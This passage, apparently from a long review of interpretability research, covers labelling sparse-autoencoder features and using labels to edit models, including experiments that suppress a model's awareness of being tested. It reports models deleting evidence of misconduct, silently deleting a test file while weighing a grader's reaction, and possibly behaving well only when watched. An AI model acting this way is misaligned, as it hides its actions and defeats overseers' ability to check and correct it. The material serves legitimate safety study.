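The researchers swapped groups of neurons because they found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough to change the answer. The tasks included naming capitals, changing the tense of verbs and converting units. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups, except when the labels concerned numbers. Groups chosen by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the relevant words did much better. So GPT-2 had neurons that helped carry these concepts, but the labels mostly failed to identify them.

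These results are from 2023 and concern neurons, so the error rates do not carry over to SAE features, but the problem of vague wording does. For example, the label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves open whether the neuron should fire on question marks, and more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contained the phrase "related to". Vaguer labels are harder to prove wrong. The researchers suggest that explanations might work better in a programming language than in English.

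### Why activations alone leave the effect open

The interventional test would still be needed even with a better score based on activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation-based evidence does not, in general, determine even whether an edit will raise or lower an output.

One of their examples shows why. An activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on every text anyone has run, and the model's output is $x_2$. Anyone who only observes the model will find that $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly. But adding 1 to $x_1$ alone leaves the output unchanged, while adding 1 to $x_2$ raises it by 1. Observation cannot separate the two numbers' effects because they always change together on ordinary text, whereas an edit changes just one. The same problem arises whenever an edit moves the activation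 in a direction in which the observed activations do not vary. This limit also applies to labels written from the text that activates a feature, because they rest on the same kind of evidence.

Researchers who can open up the model have another source of evidence, the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each number of the activation. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the edit makes to it, and $F$ is the output of interest, the predicted effect averaged over prompts is

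$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Computing the gradient takes one extra pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the output from a feature's activation. They used four language models and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

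A prediction of no change counted as wrong, which helps explain why the probe's result looks worse than guessing. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was active only earlier in the prompt. It also got effect sizes wrong. For steering along the features that one activation-based method had selected, the gradient's estimate of the effect was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's.

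The ranking of features can mislead in the same way. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd, which seemed linked to the answer, raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

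A gradient gives a feature's effect only on the output that someone chose to measure. It does not produce a label or show the feature's effects on other outputs.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

To label a feature's effect, an explainer has to see which outputs change. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of showing it those changes.

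The cheaper method, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction $v$ and passes it straight through the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before this step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. The highest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the list of tokens.

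To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature and had the model continue openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features picked at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts the label fitted, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with ordinary labels, 55% with TokenChange labels and 57% with VocabProj labels. Ordinary labels therefore carry some information about a feature's effects, and labels designed to describe those effects carry somewhat more, but even with these the judge was wrong more than 40% of the time.

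Ordinary labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the methods worked best on both tests. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the idea of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The output-based labels also helped the researchers find text that activates some "dead" features, which had not fired in earlier searches.

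Paulo and colleagues turned the same idea into a score. In intervention scoring, the model under study writes some text normally and some while the researcher alters the feature. A scorer then judges how much more probable the label $z$ becomes after reading the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

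If the log-probability of a label rises from −20 to −14, the score is 6, which means the label has become about 400 ($e^6$) times as probable.

A strong enough intervention makes any feature look easy to interpret, because it can leave the model repeating one word, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much it shifts the model's next-token probabilities on average.

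They also give a reason to prefer such labels for very capable models. To explain what activates a feature, an explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard if the model is doing something difficult. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple to describe. This advantage depends on someone recognising the effect. A scorer can identify a feature that makes a model write about reputation from a few sentences of output, but might not notice one that makes its predictions of protein structures slightly worse.

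### Reading a feature's role from the weights

VocabProj can describe a feature without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extended this approach to other parts of the network. They compare the direction that activates a feature with the model's representation of each input token to find which tokens tend to activate it. They also compare the direction that the feature adds with the output vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and with the attention heads in the next layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a feature can change which other positions a token's position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it.

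Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are spelled similarly, the model represents those tokens similarly, and the promotion is concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three criteria. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, so these percentages depend partly on that choice. The criteria are also narrow, and the tourism feature that promotes Malibu and Puglia would probably fail on spelling even though its effect is easy to describe.

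In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that promote a clear set of tokens rises from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last. The share activated by a clear set of tokens starts high and then falls. An output-based label would therefore suit a late feature better than an early one.

Liu and Deng checked their interpretations by ablation. They paired each semantic feature with an equally large feature that failed the criteria, then compared the effects of removing each one on the token scores. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the model. They ran a similar check on features that appeared to direct attention. In the typical pair, removing a feature that seemed to set what a position attends to changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing its match.

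A feature of this kind may fire on text about contracts and get the label "legal language", while its main effect is to change which earlier words the model attends to. The label would fit every example but wouldn't help predict what ablating the feature would do.

### Agents that design their own tests

Several research groups now have language models run successive tests like those Templeton and colleagues designed by hand. The model proposes rival labels for a feature, writes text to test them, and revises them based on the results.

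Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 for every step:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes several different labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right.
3. The system runs this text through the model under study and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the label, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
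5. Once it has settled every label or run out of rounds, it combines the accepted labels into a final description, which may have several parts.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In SAGE's tests, the feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", and the final label covers only "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B that concerns locks in computer code, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and confirmed that the feature did not fire.

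Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. In their main test, a language model writes new sentences from a label, and a sentence succeeds if it drives the feature above half of its highest known activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate was 0.59 for SAGE's labels and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. The gain was smaller for the correlation between predicted and real activations on existing text, which was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Results varied widely across layers. In the deepest layer tested in Qwen3-4B, SAGE's success rate was only 0.28, compared with 0.09 for Neuronpedia.

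Han and colleagues describe the sentence-writing test as a measure of causal validity. The test is an experiment on the input. It shows that text fitting the label causes the feature to fire, but it doesn't show what the feature itself causes.

The evidence for a second system is weaker than it first appears. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise a one-shot label up to four times, testing each version on text that should activate the feature and on matched text that should not. They then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original label and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. By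 that standard, GPT-4o mini's revisions were on average worse than its first attempts, and the other two models' results were close to chance. Individual cases can still be convincing. One feature's original label, about technology and troubleshooting, missed that the feature responds to informal French, and every revision included it.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also test a feature's effect by steering, but by default the result does not affect the ranking. They note that a label's quality depends on whether the agent can think of informative tests, and that agents are worse at this for abstract or context-dependent features.

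DAFI, an agent built by Liu, Li and colleagues, tests a feature's triggers and effects together. On 100 features, its descriptions of triggers scored 91%, against 78% for SAGE, and its descriptions of effects scored 67%, against 28% for TokenChange. The comparison favours DAFI because it revised its descriptions using the same scores that later ranked it. A different judge model agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions on effects, so the gain is probably not due only to the choice of judge.

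The drawback of DAFI is that it uses about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, compared with about 4,800 for TokenChange. A dictionary of a million features would take about 758 billion tokens. An overseer could use the agent only on features that look worrying, but they would have to choose those features by their one-shot labels, so a harmful feature with a harmless-sounding label would never reach the agent.

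### Counterexamples and known answers

Agents and scorers both need passages that fit a label but do not activate the feature, such as one about a bus stop for the label "the word 'stop'". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select such passages by their similarity to text that activates the feature. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that these closer comparisons expose biases in earlier methods. They also improved the labels by dividing each one into components and refining them step by step.

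The search for counterexamples has cast particular doubt on supposed reasoning features. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) take tokens they suspect of activating a feature and insert them into other text to see whether the tokens alone activate it. They also have a language model look for further counterexamples. They suggest why such features might respond to surface cues. Reasoning takes many forms, but certain words may often accompany it, and the penalty on using many features at once can lead an SAE to favour those words over everything that varies around them.

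Nobody has a correct answer to check a real feature's label against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 functions built to have known behaviour. Some perform arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, for instance by giving high values to words about road transport, or by returning the capital of any country outside South America. An agent can test a function on any input and must then describe what the function does.

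The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often began with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't reveal that a function responds to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start from, only two of them relevant, its success rate on such functions rose from 56% to 89%. So GPT-4 could usually recognise the concept from an example, and its main difficulty was finding one. It also tended to miss exceptions that affected only a small part of a function's inputs.

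Much stronger models are now available, and they would probably think of more words to try. But FIND contains only functions that people designed and can describe, so a good result on it would not show how an agent handles a feature that matches no human concept.

### Unnatural states and untried inputs

Many tests of what a feature does amplify the feature, which risks putting the model in an unnatural state, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had trouble finding a level of amplification that produced a visible effect without ruining the text, so they used four levels for every feature. Guo and colleagues measured how quickly gradient-based predictions of a feature's effect go wrong as steering gets stronger. At about the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that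 strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. A label based on very strong steering may therefore describe how the model behaves when it is breaking down.

Setting a feature to zero in a context where it would normally be active can create a combination of values that ordinary text never produces. This is true even though ablation seems gentler because most features are already at zero on most tokens. Guo and colleagues found that almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which their observed activations varied. But they had at most eleven prompts in each group, which can cover no more than ten directions, so this figure reflects the small sample as well as how unusual the edit was.

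A successful intervention is also weaker evidence than it seems that the SAE has found the units the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones on a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

Better statistics can solve part of the problem. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a test of whether a feature is necessary, which compares the model's behaviour with and without the feature, one pair of runs after another. Researchers can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough without increasing the risk of a false positive. The method also limits the share of false discoveries across a whole dictionary, which matters when researchers test thousands of features and some would pass by luck. But these guarantees cover only the kind of prompts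 that the researchers sample. If a feature has a different effect in a situation they never included, more runs on the same kind of prompt will not reveal it.

Reading a feature's role from the weights avoids having to choose prompts, but the readings cover only direct routes, such as from the feature to the output vocabulary or to the next layer's attention. They leave out influence that passes through several later layers. When Liu and Deng checked their readings by ablation, they used the text on which each feature fired most strongly, where an unexpected effect is most likely to have been noticed already.

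## What have edits based on labels achieved so far?

A label can be too broad, or omit part of what a feature does, and still be good enough to act on. In the most informative tests, people used labels to choose which directions to edit, then compared the result with a known right answer or an unedited model.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to edit a classifier that identifies people's professions from short professional biographies. This classifier is a good first case because it is easy to score. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The usual way to keep a classifier from relying on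 gender is to add some labelled male nurses and female professors to the training set, but the rules of the experiment did not allow this.

Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced test set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Gender and profession correspond to different answers in half of the biographies. The two percentages imply that the classifier's answers matched gender in about three-quarters of that half.

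SHIFT then takes four steps.

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person read about each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

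For the first step, let $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$ be the classifier's loss on a biography $x$ with the correct answer $y$. The effect of a feature with value $a$ is the change in $m$ when $a$ becomes zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (0 - a)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a}$$

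Here $\alpha$ takes $N = 10$ equally spaced values from 0 to 0.9, so the formula averages the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's real value. A positive result means the classifier does worse without the feature.

This left 67 features for Pythia. The researchers based each feature's label on the text that activates it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 2B and judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant.

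| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Without an equal number of random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Without the features that people rejected | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, after retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
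| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

These figures come from the version of the paper published in 2025. In a 2024 summary, the first author gave the Pythia results in whole numbers. Before the edit, the scores were 62% for profession and 87% for gender. The profession score was 89% after ablation and 93% after retraining. The ideal score for gender is about 50%, because a classifier that ignores gender will match it half the time.

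The classifiers retrained on biased data did as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though the biased data still rewarded the use of gender. If the ablation had left a usable trace of gender in the activations, the retrained classifiers could have learned to rely on it again. However, the retraining changed only the simple classifier on top of the language model. If the language model's weights had also been free to change, the model would have had more ways to recover the information.

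People also chose the features well. Marks and colleagues used the balanced test set to find the features that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated the same number of those. Profession accuracy for Pythia was 88.5%, the same as with the features that people chose. For Gemma it was 80.8%, compared with 76.0% for the features that people chose. The same automatic method applied to neurons reached only 75.5% for Pythia and made Gemma slightly less accurate than before ablation. People could not choose neurons by hand, because almost none were interpretable.

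Concept bottleneck probing was a serious competitor to SHIFT. It gives a classifier only a list of scores for how closely the model's activations match various named concepts. It reached 83.3% for Pythia and 90.2% for Gemma. The Gemma result was much better than ablation alone, but not as good as ablation followed by retraining.

### A word filter does about as well

The task is easier than it looks. Critics who reran the Pythia experiment found that most of the benefit came from ten features at the embedding, where each token enters the network. Activations there do not yet depend on the surrounding text, so these features can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she". Ablating just those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when the ten were ablated.

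The critics then deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased training data and trained a new classifier without using SAEs. It reached 93.7% on the balanced data and 89.2% in its worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining (93.1% and 89.0%). A classifier trained on the later layer that SHIFT used reached only 86.5%, so the result depends on the layer. But with a different model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

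SHIFT's first author agreed with the critique but distinguished whether the method works as intended from whether it beats simple alternatives. The ablation could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it, but it did not, so the method worked as intended. It does not beat simple alternatives on this task, however. The author also worried that SHIFT might have worked only because ablating these features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. The author considered the evidence that SHIFT would work more widely very weak, and thought that only tests on harder tasks could settle the matter.

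The author still saw one advantage over a word filter, since reading the features can reveal a false cue that nobody had noticed. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what they would find. A reader who did not know would probably have noticed too, as 55 of the 67 most influential features were in the rejected group. In a later discussion, the author put less weight on discovery and was more impressed that people who already knew about the false cue could remove it without labelled examples that separated it from the real one. The critique does not refute that claim, although the word filter needs no such examples either.

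A word filter also has a drawback, because a model may need to recognise gender for legitimate reasons. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Shan and Mueller, provides evidence that a more precise edit can avoid this. They ablated selected SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, which is larger than either model in the SHIFT experiment. When they chose the features by their estimated effect on the output, the model relied less on stereotypes that link race and gender to professions, and it recognised demographic groups from names as accurately as before.

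### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks unwanted features only during training, whereas SHIFT has to keep them at zero every time the classifier runs. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) describes CAFT and its results on three tasks.

They look for directions in two ways, with an SAE and with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which data varies most.

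1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations differ from those of the original model.
2. Use PCA to find the main directions of that difference.
3. Read the texts that lie furthest along each direction, at both ends, and pick out the directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model with those directions removed from its activations throughout.
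5. Run the finished model normally, without any ablation.

With an SAE, the researchers rank the features by several methods and then read the strongest examples of the top-ranked ones. In both versions they may use only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, not the questions they will later use to test the model.

Let the columns of $V$ be directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together span everything the researchers want to remove. During training, each activation $x$ becomes

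$$x' = (I - VV^\top)\,x$$

and the gradient of the training loss $L$, which determines how the weights change, goes through the same filter on its way back:

$$\nabla_x L = (I - VV^\top)\,\nabla_{x'} L$$

Later layers therefore receive no information along these directions, and earlier layers get no signal to write to them. CAFT removes everything along the chosen directions, whereas SHIFT sets individual feature values to zero.

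The first task was to prevent emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. The researchers used two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and Mistral Small (24 billion). Some of the directions they selected were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. With PCA, CAFT made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in Qwen and 6 times rarer in Mistral, and both models could still write insecure code. SAE features also helped, but less.

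Two comparisons make this result more convincing. When Casademunt and colleagues trained models on fewer examples of insecure code instead of using CAFT, those models were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. This suggests that CAFT did not work simply because the model learned less from its training. Directions that people had selected by reading also reduced misalignment more than random directions or the highest-ranked ones did, so the labels contributed something that the ranking alone did not.

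The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems with a false cue in every training example. In one, the model had to pick the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, but the training data also linked gender to profession. In the other, it saw two questions at once, on topics such as sport or the sentiment of a text, and had to learn which one to ignore. The researchers reversed the cue at test time, so a model that had learned it would get nearly everything wrong. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks, whereas PCA had worked better on emergent misalignment, so an overseer could not have known in advance which method to trust.

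CAFT failed when one of the paired questions was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers had difficulty finding features that separated these two closely related points of grammar. They also found that labels written by language models were still worse than those written by people, which limits how far the method can scale.

Casademunt and colleagues recommend CAFT for cases where examples of good behaviour to train on are unavailable, for instance because a model behaves well whenever its developers are looking. They do not present it as the best fix for any of these tasks, and for emergent misalignment they expect that training on such examples would work better. They also warn that the model may get around the blocked directions or learn some other bad behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

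### Does CAFT remove the concept or steer the model?

The name "concept ablation" suggests that these results occurred because the model could not use the concept and so did not learn to rely on it. In a discussion of the method, the researcher Jacob Drori pointed out another possibility. Setting a direction to zero is arbitrary, because zero is not a neutral value in activation space. If a model's activations normally have a value of −3 along a "misaligned" direction, setting that value to zero has the same effect as adding 3 units of misalignment.

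Surprisingly, this could help. Other researchers had found that adding an unwanted direction during training can stop a model from acquiring the corresponding trait. The added direction already supplies whatever the trait contributes to the task, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the researchers remove the direction after training, the trait disappears too. CAFT might work in the same way, by steering the model towards the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

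One of CAFT's developers replied that the method both changes the activations and blocks the gradients. To test these separately, the developer ran one version that changed the activations but let the gradients through, and another that blocked the gradients but left the activations unchanged. In one of the two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, it had no effect on misalignment, while blocking only the gradients gave most of full CAFT's benefit.

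Drori predicted that in the first of these models the ablation was really steering towards misalignment. The developer then replaced the ablation with a constant push based on the average amount the ablation removes. Subtracting this average worked in the model where changing the activations had been enough, and adding it worked in the other model. In both, the push had to be three to five times as large as the average to recover nearly the full effect. The developer considered this consistent with Drori's prediction, but could not fully explain why blocking the gradients had helped in only one model.

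The labels were good enough to select useful directions in both models, but the same operation apparently pushed one model towards misalignment and the other away from it. An overseer who ablated those directions in a finished model to make it safer might instead make it less safe.

### Making a frontier model less aware of a test

Anthropic has edited its own frontier models during safety evaluations to measure their behaviour rather than to repair it. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes an attempt to find out how much this affected the model's behaviour.

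The testers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

The testers then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional / hypothetical" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, which researchers obtain by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. In one pair, the first prompt described a scenario as fictional and the second described it as real. Researchers choose the prompts first, so they don't have to guess a label for the direction afterwards, but the direction can still contain other differences between the two prompts.

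Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of the scenarios. For most directions, the rate was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the testers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the misbehavior was not just a result of disturbing the model.

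The 8 to 9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, and Anthropic had set the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves outside tests. The result also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, which is one or a few responses. In a test about financial crimes, where the model had mentioned testing only 10% of the time, misbehaviour stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without any edit, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts.

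The edits also had side effects. Overly strong steering produced garbled text, and the testers excluded those responses from the analysis. In one scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such an action. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have led the model to take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or may have made it reason less well.

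The labels can also be read in more than one way. Suppressing the feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" had some of the strongest effects in a separate set of longer, simulated conversations. In one, the edited model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", and wrote that this broke the rules. Anthropic takes such results as evidence about awareness of tests. But a model might also need a sense of what is suspicious to recognise a harmful request, and the misbehaviour in these conversations was mostly compliance with such requests. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features' examples refer to good or bad conduct.

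Later versions of the experiment produced weaker effects. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found only slight increases in misbehaviour in a few settings. This time random features had similar but smaller effects in the simulated conversations, and suppressing some of the chosen directions made the model behave better. The edits made no significant difference in two tests of practical biology knowledge, so they gave no sign that the model had been hiding its ability.

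Anthropic used only contrastive vectors on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. It built control vectors from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

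Another episode with the same model shows why a team might not want to depend on SAE labels for this purpose. During training, the model deleted a test file without mentioning it in its report. A tool that translates activations into words indicated that the model was considering how a grader would react. The SAE had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader and suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to include one. An overseer working only from the labelled features would therefore have had no feature for grader awareness to suppress.

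Anthropic continued these edits on Claude Mythos 5. In an experiment in that model's *System Card* (2026), steering against awareness of grading changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated much more often than earlier models did, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. By September 2026, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1's internals relied on translating activations into words (*System Card*, 2026).

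### Every target was a known one

In all of these experiments, someone suspected the unwanted concept before anyone looked for its direction. Marks and colleagues had put the link between gender and profession into their data. Casademunt and colleagues knew about emergent misalignment from earlier work, so directions related to crime and violence stood out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in its responses that the scenarios were tests.

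The concepts were also easy to put into words, yet the available features did not always match them. None of the ten features that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a label that meant "an AI developer is testing me". One of the closest labels was "Lessons or tests from fate or God". CAFT failed at the finer distinction between two kinds of grammar question.

Finally, people could check whether the edits had worked, because they knew which biographies described nurses and could recognise a malicious answer. Marks and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will eventually help with a harder version of the problem, in which a model is trained only on examples where the rewarded answer is both correct and the one overseers approve of. An overseer would then have to decide which features to remove without being able to tell from the model's answers whether the choice was correct.

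## Can an edit guard against a problem nobody has thought of?

An overseer who edits a model needs a target, and in the experiments so far someone suspected the target beforehand. Under one proposal, the overseer would instead list every feature in the model, read every label, and edit whatever looks dangerous. This would let the overseer remove a danger nobody had predicted, provided they recognised it on the list.

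### The hope of a complete list

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, calls this enumerative safety and credits the phrase to Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues described it in their paper on superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and the most promising path they saw was to identify all of its features. This would give them what logicians call a universal quantifier, a way to make claims about every member of a set. If $F$ is the set of features the model uses, and $D(f)$ means that feature $f$ is dangerous, the claim is

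$$\forall f \in F:\ \neg D(f)$$

A single dangerous feature makes this claim false, however many harmless ones the overseer has checked. Removing gender from a classifier was less demanding, because an edit that caught most of the relevant features already helped a great deal. $F$ contains the features the model uses, which may not be the ones in an SAE's dictionary, so checking the whole dictionary proves the claim only if the dictionary includes every feature in $F$.

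The list would be easy to make without superposition, because each neuron would be one feature. Elhage and colleagues thought researchers might train models that avoid superposition, though these would probably perform much worse, or search for the feature directions after training, as SAEs do. But nobody knows how many features such a search would need to find. They also warned that a description must hold beyond a narrow range of text, because claims about safety have to hold on unfamiliar inputs too.

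Olah (2023) returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, noting that machine learning usually measures average performance, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case. A complete set of features might provide a way to reason about everything a model could do, but Olah called this vague and highly speculative.

Segerie thinks the plan would fail even with a complete list, because features are not good or bad in themselves. A feature that fires on guns may be found in a model that would use one or in a model that can only recognise one. Segerie also expects the dangerous properties to be broad abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness, which draw on many ordinary features. For the latter, a model might need to represent the date, its location and what its users need, and deleting any of these features would make it less useful. The post also quotes Evan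 Hubinger, an alignment researcher, on models that have not yet had a chance to misbehave. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model may have no plan to seize power until it sees an opportunity, so a list of its features made before then might contain nothing alarming.

If combinations of features can be dangerous, the overseer has to check them as well as individual features. A dictionary of a million features contains about 500 billion pairs.

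In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie and Bushnaq (2023) debated whether a better kind of list is possible. Segerie suggested that deception might be so diffuse that no single part of a model is deceptive. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought that the field was looking at the wrong units. Someone with a record of every transistor in a laptop would learn little by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser, but could use the record to reconstruct program code, whose parts can be understood separately. Bushnaq expected something similar to be possible for neural networks, because a model that does well on text it has never seen must be following rules simpler than its billions of weights. This is a reason to think that a complete description exists, but not that its units would be SAE features.

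### What a dictionary leaves out

The most obvious gap is the error term, without which GPT-4 did much worse in the experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Even a seemingly small loss of performance can leave a lot unexplained. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant points out that GPT-2 gets most of the way to GPT-4's score on ordinary text, because much of that score comes from simple things such as grammar. This participant roughly estimates that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes something no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could be everything that makes the newer model more capable, which is what the overseer most needs to check. Another participant was more hopeful about the field and replied that the two models differ in a few crucial places, which a good explanation might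 still capture. But this participant was pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it would have to meet a "99.9% style bar".

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the missing part can matter for safety. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using a training set of about 4,000 prompts. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text, for instance in a request to repeat it in capital letters.

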